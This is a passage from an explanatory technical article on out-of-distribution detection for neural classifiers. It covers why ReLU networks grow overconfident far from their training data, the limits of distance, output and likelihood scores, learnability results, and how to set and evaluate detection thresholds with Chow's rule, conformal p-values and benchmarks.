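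4. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the category with the largest slope tends to 1.

The theorem assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues think almost any normally trained network meets this condition. When it does, slopes are equal only in a negligible set of directions.

Suppose that in the last region the logit for "cat" is 0.2α + 1 and the logit for "dog" is 0.1α + 3. The classifier gives "cat" a probability of 27% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 100. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10, a standard way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the rise to 99.97% until α = 820. The maximum logit and the energy also fail when the largest slope is positive, because the top logit then rises without limit and both scores rate the input as more familiar the farther away it gets.

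Some other designs avoid arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. Hein and colleagues proved that every category's probability approaches 1/K far from those points, because all the bumps fade with distance. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network for each input, also prevents arbitrarily high confidence by keeping the logits bounded, according to *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024).

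Rashid and colleagues' own remedy is an extra category for unfamiliar inputs. If G(x) stands for the network's features, the logit of the extra category is

z(x) = w · G(x)² + b,

where the squaring applies to each feature separately and all the weights in w are positive. The ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the features, so the squared term eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues proved that the probability of an original category can then never tend to 1. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra category wins in almost every direction.

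One test of the extra category used random images with all values multiplied by 10,000. At the usual threshold, an ordinary classifier accepted at least 99% of them as familiar, whichever of five datasets it was trained on. With the extra category, FPR95 was zero on all five datasets. A classifier trained with the energy loss still had an FPR95 of 100% on four of them.

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so real photographs can't be 10,000 times too bright, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to such a bounded space. On more realistic unfamiliar images, the extra category had an average FPR95 of 6% for CIFAR-10 and 26% for CIFAR-100. An extra category without the squared term, trained on the same outliers, did about as well, at 6% and 28%. The good results therefore seem to come from the training outliers, and the squared term matters mainly for inputs far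 from the training data. A detector that fitted Gaussian distributions to the features also had an FPR95 of zero on the far-away images, but 38% and 66% on the realistic ones. The proof describes only what happens as α goes to infinity, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will notice an unfamiliar animal that looks rather like a cat.

### Features that overlap

Li and colleagues focus on unfamiliar inputs of this kind and argue that most detectors measure the wrong thing. An operator wants to know whether an input came from a different distribution, but distance scores measure whether its features are far from the training features, and output scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give.

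In one experiment, a network trained on only three CIFAR-10 categories (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. When the network was then given photographs of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar categories with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to represent the difference between cats and dogs.

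A better distance measure can't help if familiar and unfamiliar images have the same features. To estimate how often this happens, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and computed features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. They then trained a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate the two groups, and tested it on images they had held back. The oracle had far more information than any detector in use, because a real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar images to learn from. It still made errors on the harder sets, particularly ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of things outside the 1,000 categories. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better.

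Li and colleagues found a second source of error. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in feature space, so features that separate familiar from unfamiliar images can get lost among the many that don't. Reducing the features to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, with the number that worked best chosen for each set of unfamiliar images, raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

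An operator could not choose the best directions in practice, because they depend on what the unfamiliar images look like. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at spotting photographs from the nature collection iNaturalist and close-ups of textures. Two refinements of the Mahalanobis distance are meant to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but they gave the transformers little or no improvement.

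### Uncertainty about the label

Output scores inherit the problem of overlapping features. They also confuse an unfamiliar input with an ambiguous one.

Many ImageNet photographs show several things, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and found that classifiers were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the output scores was around 0.6.

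Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled the dogs "truck", and its confidence was distributed almost as it was for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. Larger networks made similar mistakes. The output scores of ImageNet classifiers were close to chance at distinguishing photographs of striped surfaces from familiar images.

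Li and colleagues also measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet networks on three sets of unfamiliar images. The average was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and more than 60% for the maximum logit, the energy and the entropy.

The same pattern appeared in text with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. The threshold that passed 95% of those also passed 95% or 96% of pairs from SNLI, a collection drawn from image captions, so the scores were no better than chance at telling SNLI pairs from familiar ones. More than 80% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia passed too. The SNLI result is less serious than it looks, because SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers. The model may answer many of those pairs correctly, and an operator concerned only with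 errors would want those to pass.

### What the usual repairs achieve

To test outlier exposure, Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outliers. The second was better at detecting most sets of new categories, though not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers in training. But its classification accuracy was more than 10% lower on corrupted images and on images of familiar categories from other collections. It was also substantially lower on ordinary test images, where Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no loss. Training a network to be undecided about a wide range of images can apparently also make it undecided about unclear images of familiar categories.

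A category for "anything else" also depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, and filled the extra category with cups and skyscrapers. The network then correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A third repair is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which falls as familiar data accumulate. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian final layer to the features of an existing network, using the categories airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the uncertainty about the layer's weights shrank and detection got worse, falling toward the level of an ordinary network with no such uncertainty.

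That experiment may overstate the problem for ensembles. A single linear layer has few weights, and enough data can determine them all. In a large network, many different settings of the weights can give the same outputs for every cat and dog but different outputs for an airplane, and training on more cats and dogs will not remove the difference. However, five separately trained networks may still agree about the airplane if they all rely on the same few features.

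Combining scores doesn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the softmax score, after putting both on the same scale. The sum did better than either score on textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If the network gives an unfamiliar dog the same features as a familiar cat, neither score can detect that the dog is unfamiliar.

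Larger networks trained on more data do have better features. The largest that Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of internet images. Even with its features, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, and the best practical detector's was lower still.

### The case for the scores

The results for large networks can also support a more favourable view. Li and colleagues themselves recommend that anyone who uses a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs start with broad pre-training, in which the network first learns from a large and varied collection. On textures, the softmax score's FPR95 was 66% with a standard 50-layer network and 48% with the large version of DINOv2. Across 54 networks, the AUROC rose almost linearly with classification accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the choice of pre-training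 data made more difference.

Some of the best results on ImageNet-OOD came from networks that had already been trained on the "unfamiliar" categories. The test draws its photographs from a larger version of ImageNet, and several of the top networks had learned from that version before their final training on the 1,000 categories. This makes the test less informative about truly new things. An operator still benefits, though, if a network learned to represent dogs before it was trained to separate cats from trucks.

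The criticism that the scores measure the wrong thing also depends on what the operator wants. When a familiar photograph has several correct labels, the classifier is more likely to choose one that someone will dispute. An operator who wants to catch doubtful answers may want that photograph flagged. Guérin and colleagues showed that even a perfect OOD detector misses errors on familiar images, and uncertainty about the label can help find those errors.

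Li and colleagues prefer to ask whether an input came from another distribution, but that is also hard to answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that input x did so depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID). Calculating the numerator requires a description of the unfamiliar inputs, which is usually unavailable. Li and colleagues concede that an "anything else" category needs representative examples, and that this is unrealistic in settings such as autonomous driving, where the unexpected inputs keep changing. A score that measures something related may therefore be the best available.

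More recent tests suggest that the scores can do well when the unfamiliar images differ enough from the familiar ones. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran several detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and found high AUROCs for many kinds of unfamiliar images. But they object that it is hard to tell from the scores what kind of change has occurred, because flipped photographs, butterflies and digits can all get similar scores.

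Jaziri and colleagues proved that any single number computed from an input will miss some changes in the data, provided that different inputs can share the same value. Suppose the score is average brightness, and half the images at each brightness show cats and half show dogs. A stream of only the cat images would have the same distribution of scores as the original mix, and so would a stream of only the dog images. No threshold on brightness could detect either change or tell them apart. The researchers therefore compute several statistics while a diffusion model removes noise from the input in stages, and use them together to identify the type of change.

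### Why house numbers look likely

Density models can also miss unfamiliar inputs, although they don't depend on labels and so seem to avoid the classifier's problem. Around 2018, researchers found that Bishop's rule of flagging inputs with low density, or likelihood, can fail badly for images. Glow, a neural network that learns the density of images, gives photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. Yet Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that the images Glow generates never look like house numbers.

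Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) note in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that the simpler collection consistently gets the higher likelihood, so a model trained on house numbers does not make the same mistake about CIFAR-10. The failure also occurs without a deep network. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10. Flagging low likelihoods gave an AUROC of 0.02 on house numbers, which means that house numbers almost always got higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

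One explanation, the typical-set argument, is that the densest part of a distribution can contain almost none of its samples. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. In a Gaussian with that many dimensions, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one, the density is highest at the centre. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that average one each, so it is almost always close to 3,072. The distance is therefore about √3,072, or 55.4, and typically varies by less than one. Fewer than one sample in ten trillion lands within a distance of 50.

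The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high as at a typical sample, but the region around the centre is so small compared with the shell at 55.4 that samples almost never fall there. If the centre represents a plain grey image, the model gives that image the highest density but will practically never generate it. The shell is the distribution's typical set, and a detector should arguably flag inputs that are too likely as well as too unlikely.

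Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for a batch of M inputs:

1. Compute −log p(x) for every training image and take the average. This estimates the model's entropy, H.
2. Draw many batches of M images from held-out familiar data. For each batch, find the average of −log p(x) and its distance from H.
3. Set the threshold so that 99% of these distances fall below it.
4. Raise the alarm for a new batch if its distance from H exceeds the threshold.

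With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every ten-image batch, while wrongly flagging about 1% of familiar batches. It did much worse when familiar and unfamiliar images had similar likelihoods, flagging only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even with 150 images in each. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, the CIFAR images had almost the same spread of likelihoods as the faces, and the test could not tell them apart.

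Most detectors also have to judge one input at a time. Wang and colleagues compared four tests on single images, using neural networks that predict each pixel from the ones before it. The two-sided test flags unusually high or low likelihoods. The white-noise test checks whether the errors in the pixel predictions are uncorrelated, as they should be if the image resembles the training data. The likelihood ratio compares the model with a general image compressor. The table gives the tests' AUROCs for three combinations of datasets. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs with more varied subjects than CIFAR-10.

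| Test | Trained on CIFAR-10, given SVHN | Trained on TinyImageNet, given CIFAR-10 | Trained on TinyImageNet, given SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Two-sided likelihood | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| White noise | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that these models do contain information about which inputs are unfamiliar, since a better test can recover what the raw likelihood hides. But no test was best in every comparison. Their white-noise test also worked well with a simple linear model of the pixels. This suggests that texture alone is enough to separate the usual test sets, so good results on them don't show that a detector can recognise new kinds of object.

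Li and colleagues object that typicality also depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. In the Gaussian example, the centre looks highly abnormal because its distance from the centre is zero, while nearly every sample is about 55 away. But the centre would look normal if the detector measured the average of the 3,072 numbers, which is close to zero for nearly every sample.

**Entropy.** Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer a different explanation. If inputs come from a distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model P is

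average of log p(x) = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the model. The second, the entropy of Q, measures how varied the incoming inputs are and does not depend on the model. Inputs from a simple distribution can therefore get a high likelihood even if that distribution is far from the model.

Suppose half of all familiar images are plain grey, and the other half are drawn equally from 1,024 detailed pictures. A perfect model gives grey a probability of 1/2 and each detailed picture 1/2,048, so the average log-likelihood of familiar images is −6 in base 2. If the camera breaks and sends only grey images, the average rises to −1, because the fall in the images' entropy from 6 to 0 outweighs the rise in their divergence from the model from 0 to 1. Images of house numbers are plausibly much simpler than photographs of frogs and trucks,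 though Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

Likelihood ratios reduce this problem. The detector subtracts the log-likelihood under a reference model R, so the average becomes KL(Q ‖ R) − KL(Q ‖ P) and the entropy cancels. Reference models have included image compressors such as PNG, models trained on millions of unrelated images, and models trained on distorted copies of the familiar data. The reference model stands in for a model of the unfamiliar inputs, which the detector lacks, and a poor one can give misleading scores. In the table, the likelihood ratio did worse than chance on CIFAR-10 when the model had learned from TinyImageNet.

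The model can also be wrong. If familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap, a perfect model would give the unfamiliar ones a density of zero, whatever their entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that this doesn't happen in practice, so poor fit is probably part of the explanation. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019), Kamoi and Kobayashi suggest one source of poor fit. Many models generate images by smoothly transforming a Gaussian, which has a single peak. If the data form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers, the transformation has to stretch that peak over both, which leaves high density in the gap between them. Starting from a distribution with two peaks lowered the likelihood of unfamiliar images. But a model with a single peak still had the problem when Kamoi and Kobayashi trained it on only one kind of clothing,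 so clustering can't be the full explanation.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density would be an unreliable guide even with a perfect model. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarise the argument, the same data can be described in different coordinates, and the choice of coordinates changes which inputs have low density. For example, if lengths are spread evenly between 1 and 10 centimetres, every length has the same density, 1/9. If the lengths are recorded as base-10 logarithms instead, the density becomes x ln(10)/9, where x is the length in centimetres. This is 0.26 at 1 centimetre and 2.6 at 10, so a detector that flags densities below 1 would flag the short lengths but not the long ones, although the objects are the same.

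The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because changing the coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. Li and colleagues use this to argue that p(x) alone is the wrong quantity. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their density under the correct model gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far below zero fits the familiar data badly, but it gets an AUROC of 0.92 because it ranks larger numbers as less familiar. The correct model does worse because it also flags familiar inputs far below zero, where unfamiliar ones rarely occur.

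Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. When they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike, the Gaussians described familiar images less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Newer generative models also miss some unfamiliar inputs. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often rebuild accurately from noisy versions despite never having seen any in training.

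What counts as unfamiliar also depends on how finely someone describes the inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of individual breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog looks less familiar than any cat. A model that records only "dog" or "cat" wouldn't make this mistake and would be more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs such as airplanes, but it couldn't detect a new breed.

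### What a detector can learn in principle

All these failures raise the question of whether any method could succeed using familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied this with the theory of probably approximately correct learning, which asks when a learner's error must approach the best possible as its data grow. Let S be a sample of n familiar examples, A(S) the rule that an algorithm produces from them, and R(h) the error rate of rule h on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

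average over S of [R(A(S)) − lowest possible R(h)] ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) has to work for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that the theory allows, and the lowest possible error is the lowest among the rules the algorithm can choose from.

If the theory allows every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, learning is impossible for any useful set of rules, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose a certain kind of image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and all of the unfamiliar ones. If 1% of incoming images are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts this kind, because about ten in every eleven such images are familiar. If half are unfamiliar, the best rule rejects it. The training sample looks the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

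OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. In ordinary classification, a learner can succeed if its set of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection is impossible to learn with such a set if its rules can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar and can reject any given input. They proved a similar result for AUROC, so replacing the yes-or-no rule with a ranking doesn't avoid the problem.

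Fang and colleagues also found conditions that make learning possible. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the guarantee is of little practical use. If only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible, the task is learnable if and only if each has a single rule that is nearly the best both at accepting familiar inputs and at rejecting every unfamiliar distribution that might come with it. This condition in effect restricts what unfamiliar inputs can look like. Fang and colleagues conclude that one detector shouldn't be expected to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and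 style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic because they also consider non-uniform learning, a weaker standard than the uniform learning that Fang and colleagues studied. Uniform learning requires a sample size that can be fixed in advance for a given accuracy, whatever the distributions are. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm still reaches the desired accuracy and stops, but the amount of data it needs may depend on the distribution.

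Even this weaker goal is unachievable if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), which is 25% when half the inputs are unfamiliar. The proof also disproved Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever a perfect rule exists. The counterexample uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. These rules have a VC dimension of 1, but an algorithm cannot tell from a finite sample of familiar numbers which number to exclude.

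Garov and Chaudhuri then add further assumptions. All the rows below also assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap.

| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known width separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The familiar or the unfamiliar density is smooth, to a known degree | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
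| The familiar region is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The familiar region is convex and familiar inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum size |

The method for the second row accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. If the gap is wider than τ, every accepted input must be familiar, and with enough examples the accepted regions cover nearly all familiar inputs. This is close to the nearest-neighbour score, except that the threshold comes from the theory. A smooth density has a similar effect to a gap, because a density that can't change abruptly must thin out before it reaches the boundary. This makes some detection possible even when unfamiliar inputs lie close to familiar ones.

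If the region of familiar inputs is convex, the detector can also accept everything that lies between training examples. This can fail when nearly all familiar inputs lie on the region's edge. For example, if the familiar inputs lie on a circle, the training examples are the corners of a polygon, and the rest of the circle lies outside it. This cannot happen if the familiar inputs have a probability density, because the edge then has zero probability.

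Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual test sets happen to have such favourable properties. Detection could still require an enormous amount of data. In n dimensions, covering a ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2ⁿ balls, or about 10⁹²⁵ for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, though, and most detectors measure distances between features instead of pixels. Whether there is a gap then depends on what the network has learned. Broad pre-training may create a gap between dogs and cats, but the network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks had almost none, and more photographs of cats would not have produced one.

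## Setting the threshold and checking the detector

A score only ranks inputs by how unfamiliar they look. Someone still has to choose the threshold at which the system stops relying on the classifier, and the best threshold depends on how much harm different mistakes would do.

### Chow's rule

Chow, who worked on character recognition, derived the best threshold for classification errors in 1957. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, a correct one costs nothing, and abstaining (for example, by passing the case to a person) costs C. If the classifier's top label has probability p of being correct, answering costs (1 − p)L on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

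p < 1 − C/L.

If a dermatologist's review costs $50 and a wrong diagnosis costs $500 on average, the skin classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%. If a wrong diagnosis costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 99%, and a photograph that the classifier diagnoses with 95% confidence should go to the dermatologist. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity, and that a system is badly built if nobody can reset its threshold when the stakes change. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the cost of abstaining can differ between inputs, which would suit a clinic where specialists are harder to reach at night.

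The classifier doesn't need exact probabilities to follow the rule, but its estimate does have to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. In the airplane example, the classifier gives "cat" 95% when the true probability is zero, so a threshold of 90% lets the answer through. *Removable Defects* also cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues that when the classifier comes from a restricted set, the best rule for abstaining may not be any cut-off on its own confidence, which is an argument for a separate detector.

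Operators usually lack a description of unfamiliar inputs, which they would need to set the threshold by weighing the harm of missed detections against the harm of false alarms. They can instead choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and set the threshold using familiar data alone.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any score into a rank among familiar examples. The operator keeps n familiar examples out of training (the calibration set), scores them, and computes for each new input

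p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

The 20 photographs of cats and dogs that illustrated AUROC can serve as a calibration set if the network never trained on them. Nineteen scored 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 38, and the oddly lit dog scored 60. Five pets (32, 34, 36, 38 and 60) scored at least as high as the airplane that scored 31, so its p-value is 6/21, or 0.29. No pet scored as high as the airplane that scored 65, so its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. An operator who raises the alarm at p ≤ 0.05 catches the second airplane but not the first.

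Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) state in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a familiar input is guaranteed to have a probability of at most t of getting a p-value of t or less. The alarm at 0.05 therefore goes off for at most 5% of familiar inputs. This is because one more familiar photograph, added to the 20, has a one in 21 chance of scoring highest if every ordering of the 21 scores is equally likely.

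This assumption, called exchangeability, means that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability. *ConfHit* (2026) states that independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and also requires that the score be trained without the calibration data. Successive frames of a video usually violate exchangeability because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed novel inputs. With the alarm set at 5%, a detector that outputs random numbers also satisfies the guarantee, yet it catches only about 5% of novel inputs. The size of the calibration set also limits how strict the alarm can be. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm at 1% needs at least 99 examples.

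Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee averages over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Each operator has only one set, and it may give a higher false-alarm rate than the average. With 20 examples and an alarm for any input that scores above them all, the average false-alarm rate is one in 21. But the chance that all 20 fall outside the most unusual tenth of familiar inputs is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so about one operator in eight would have an actual false-alarm rate above 10%. With 1,000 examples and a target of 5%, the actual rate will usually be between 3.5% and 6.5%. Bates and colleagues also give adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 95% of operators at every threshold at once, though the adjustment can make the detector miss more novel inputs.

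### When novel inputs are rare

A threshold that meets its target false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when novel inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are novel, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches 40% of novel inputs. It would raise about 5,000 false alarms and 40 correct ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 40 | 60 | 100 |
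| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,035 | 94,965 | 100,000 |

Only 40 of the 5,035 alarms, about one in 126, are true. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects this, because neither depends on how common novel inputs are.

If the detector still caught 40 novel inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.04% for half of the alarms to be true. Setting a threshold that strict takes about 2,500 calibration examples, and the detector would then probably catch fewer than 40 novel inputs.

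Whether 5,035 alarms are too many depends on the costs. If each check costs $1, finding a novel input costs about $126, which is cheap if missing one means a crash and expensive if it means a mislabelled holiday photograph. *Removable Defects* describes the ideal rule as a likelihood-ratio test. If π is the share of novel inputs, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, that test flags an input x when

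p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) > (F/M) × (1 − π)/π.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The detector should then flag an input x only if x is at least about ten times as likely among novel inputs as among familiar ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, x only has to be equally likely among both.

An operator can also limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs:

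1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the tolerated share of false alarms, α.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m.
4. Flag the inputs with the k smallest p-values.

To flag 40 of the 100,000 inputs with α = 10%, the 40th smallest p-value must be at most 0.00004. That is possible only with at least 24,999 calibration examples.

Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure works with conformal p-values on average over calibration sets. This was not obvious, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set and are therefore slightly correlated. The correlation does break Fisher's test, a common way to combine p-values into one verdict on a whole batch. With three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5%. (Stream monitors can instead combine successive p-values into a test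 martingale, a running total of evidence that is not expected to grow while inputs stay familiar.)

### What belongs in a test set

The operator still needs to know how many novel inputs the detector catches, and that depends on which novel inputs the testers try. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the test sets in more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice. Its benchmark runs about 40 methods on the same data. It divides novel images into near-OOD, which are hard to tell from familiar ones, and far-OOD, which are easier. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets show other objects, such as bottles and apples, while the far sets show digits, textures and scenery. Resemblance is harder to define for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well detectors did on them. Most test sets in earlier papers would count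 as far-OOD.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) similarly divided categories by meaning, picking 1,000 close to those in ImageNet and 1,000 distant ones. Both groups have the same openness under Scheirer and colleagues' formula, but they differ considerably in difficulty.

Some test images labelled as unfamiliar show things the model was trained to recognise. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found a test set that treats "pastry dough" as new although ImageNet has a category for dough. Another treats "basin" as new, but many of the basin photographs look just like ImageNet's "lakeside" images. These errors lower the scores of good detectors. If a tenth of the supposedly novel images are really familiar, even a perfect detector can't be expected to score above 0.95 on AUROC.

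They built their own collection from the larger version of ImageNet so that its images would come from the same source as the familiar ones. They removed every category above or below a familiar one in the hierarchy of labels. They also removed all organisms, because the hierarchy doesn't record, for example, that "herbivore" includes cattle. Then they spent 20 hours picking out categories that a person can reliably distinguish from the familiar ones, and six more removing mislabelled images. That left 31,807 images in 637 categories, which Li and colleagues used in the tests described earlier.

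Another flaw is tuning a detector on the same kind of novel inputs that it will later be tested on. Many scores have adjustable settings, and Zhang and colleagues list several well-known methods whose developers chose these settings using the test images. An operator can't do this, because the novel inputs haven't arrived yet. *OpenOOD v1.5* therefore tunes each method on novel categories that don't appear in the test. It also keeps the test categories out of the outliers used in training, which the benchmark's first version did not do. Even with this separation, outlier exposure helped mainly when the test images resembled the training outliers.

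Readers also have to check how each paper defines its metrics. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so their "FPR@95" is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. This differs from the FPR95 defined earlier, and a detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### New categories and new conditions

A test set can differ from the training data in camera, style or image quality as well as in what it shows. A detector may then score well by detecting a change of camera rather than unfamiliar content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky designed ImageNet-OOD to keep such covariate shift small, and most of the apparent improvement over the softmax score disappeared on it. On an older set called OpenImage-O, the maximum logit beat softmax by 3.3 percentage points of AUROC, and ASH, a newer method that deletes most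 of the network's late activations, beat softmax by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit was 0.7 points ahead of softmax and ASH was 0.3 points behind it.

They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still recognised with 98% confidence. The photograph's energy score ranked it as more familiar than over 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images before the zoom and 84% afterwards. The figure fell to about 61% for two newer scores, but only to 95% for the softmax score.

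A telling check is to apply detectors to networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar categories, so a detector should do no better than chance. Detectors did perform at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but several consistently rated blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. These scores were responding to properties of the images unrelated to what the network has learned.

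Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't reject a blurry picture of a dog, because it still shows a dog. When they added corrupted and restyled pictures of known categories to the familiar images, the AUROC of most methods on near-OOD images fell by more than 10 points. The AUROC of the softmax score fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) object in *OpenMIBOOD* that in medicine an operator may well want an alarm when the scanner changes, because training data are scarce and the classifier may perform poorly on the new images. They test detection of changed conditions separately. This seems the better practice, because operators can use the results whether or not they want an alarm for a blurry photo of a dog.

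### No method wins everywhere

In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets and found that none was consistently best. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, on 12 of the 16 pairs. With only a tenth of the training data, it beat ODIN on three. The researchers attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

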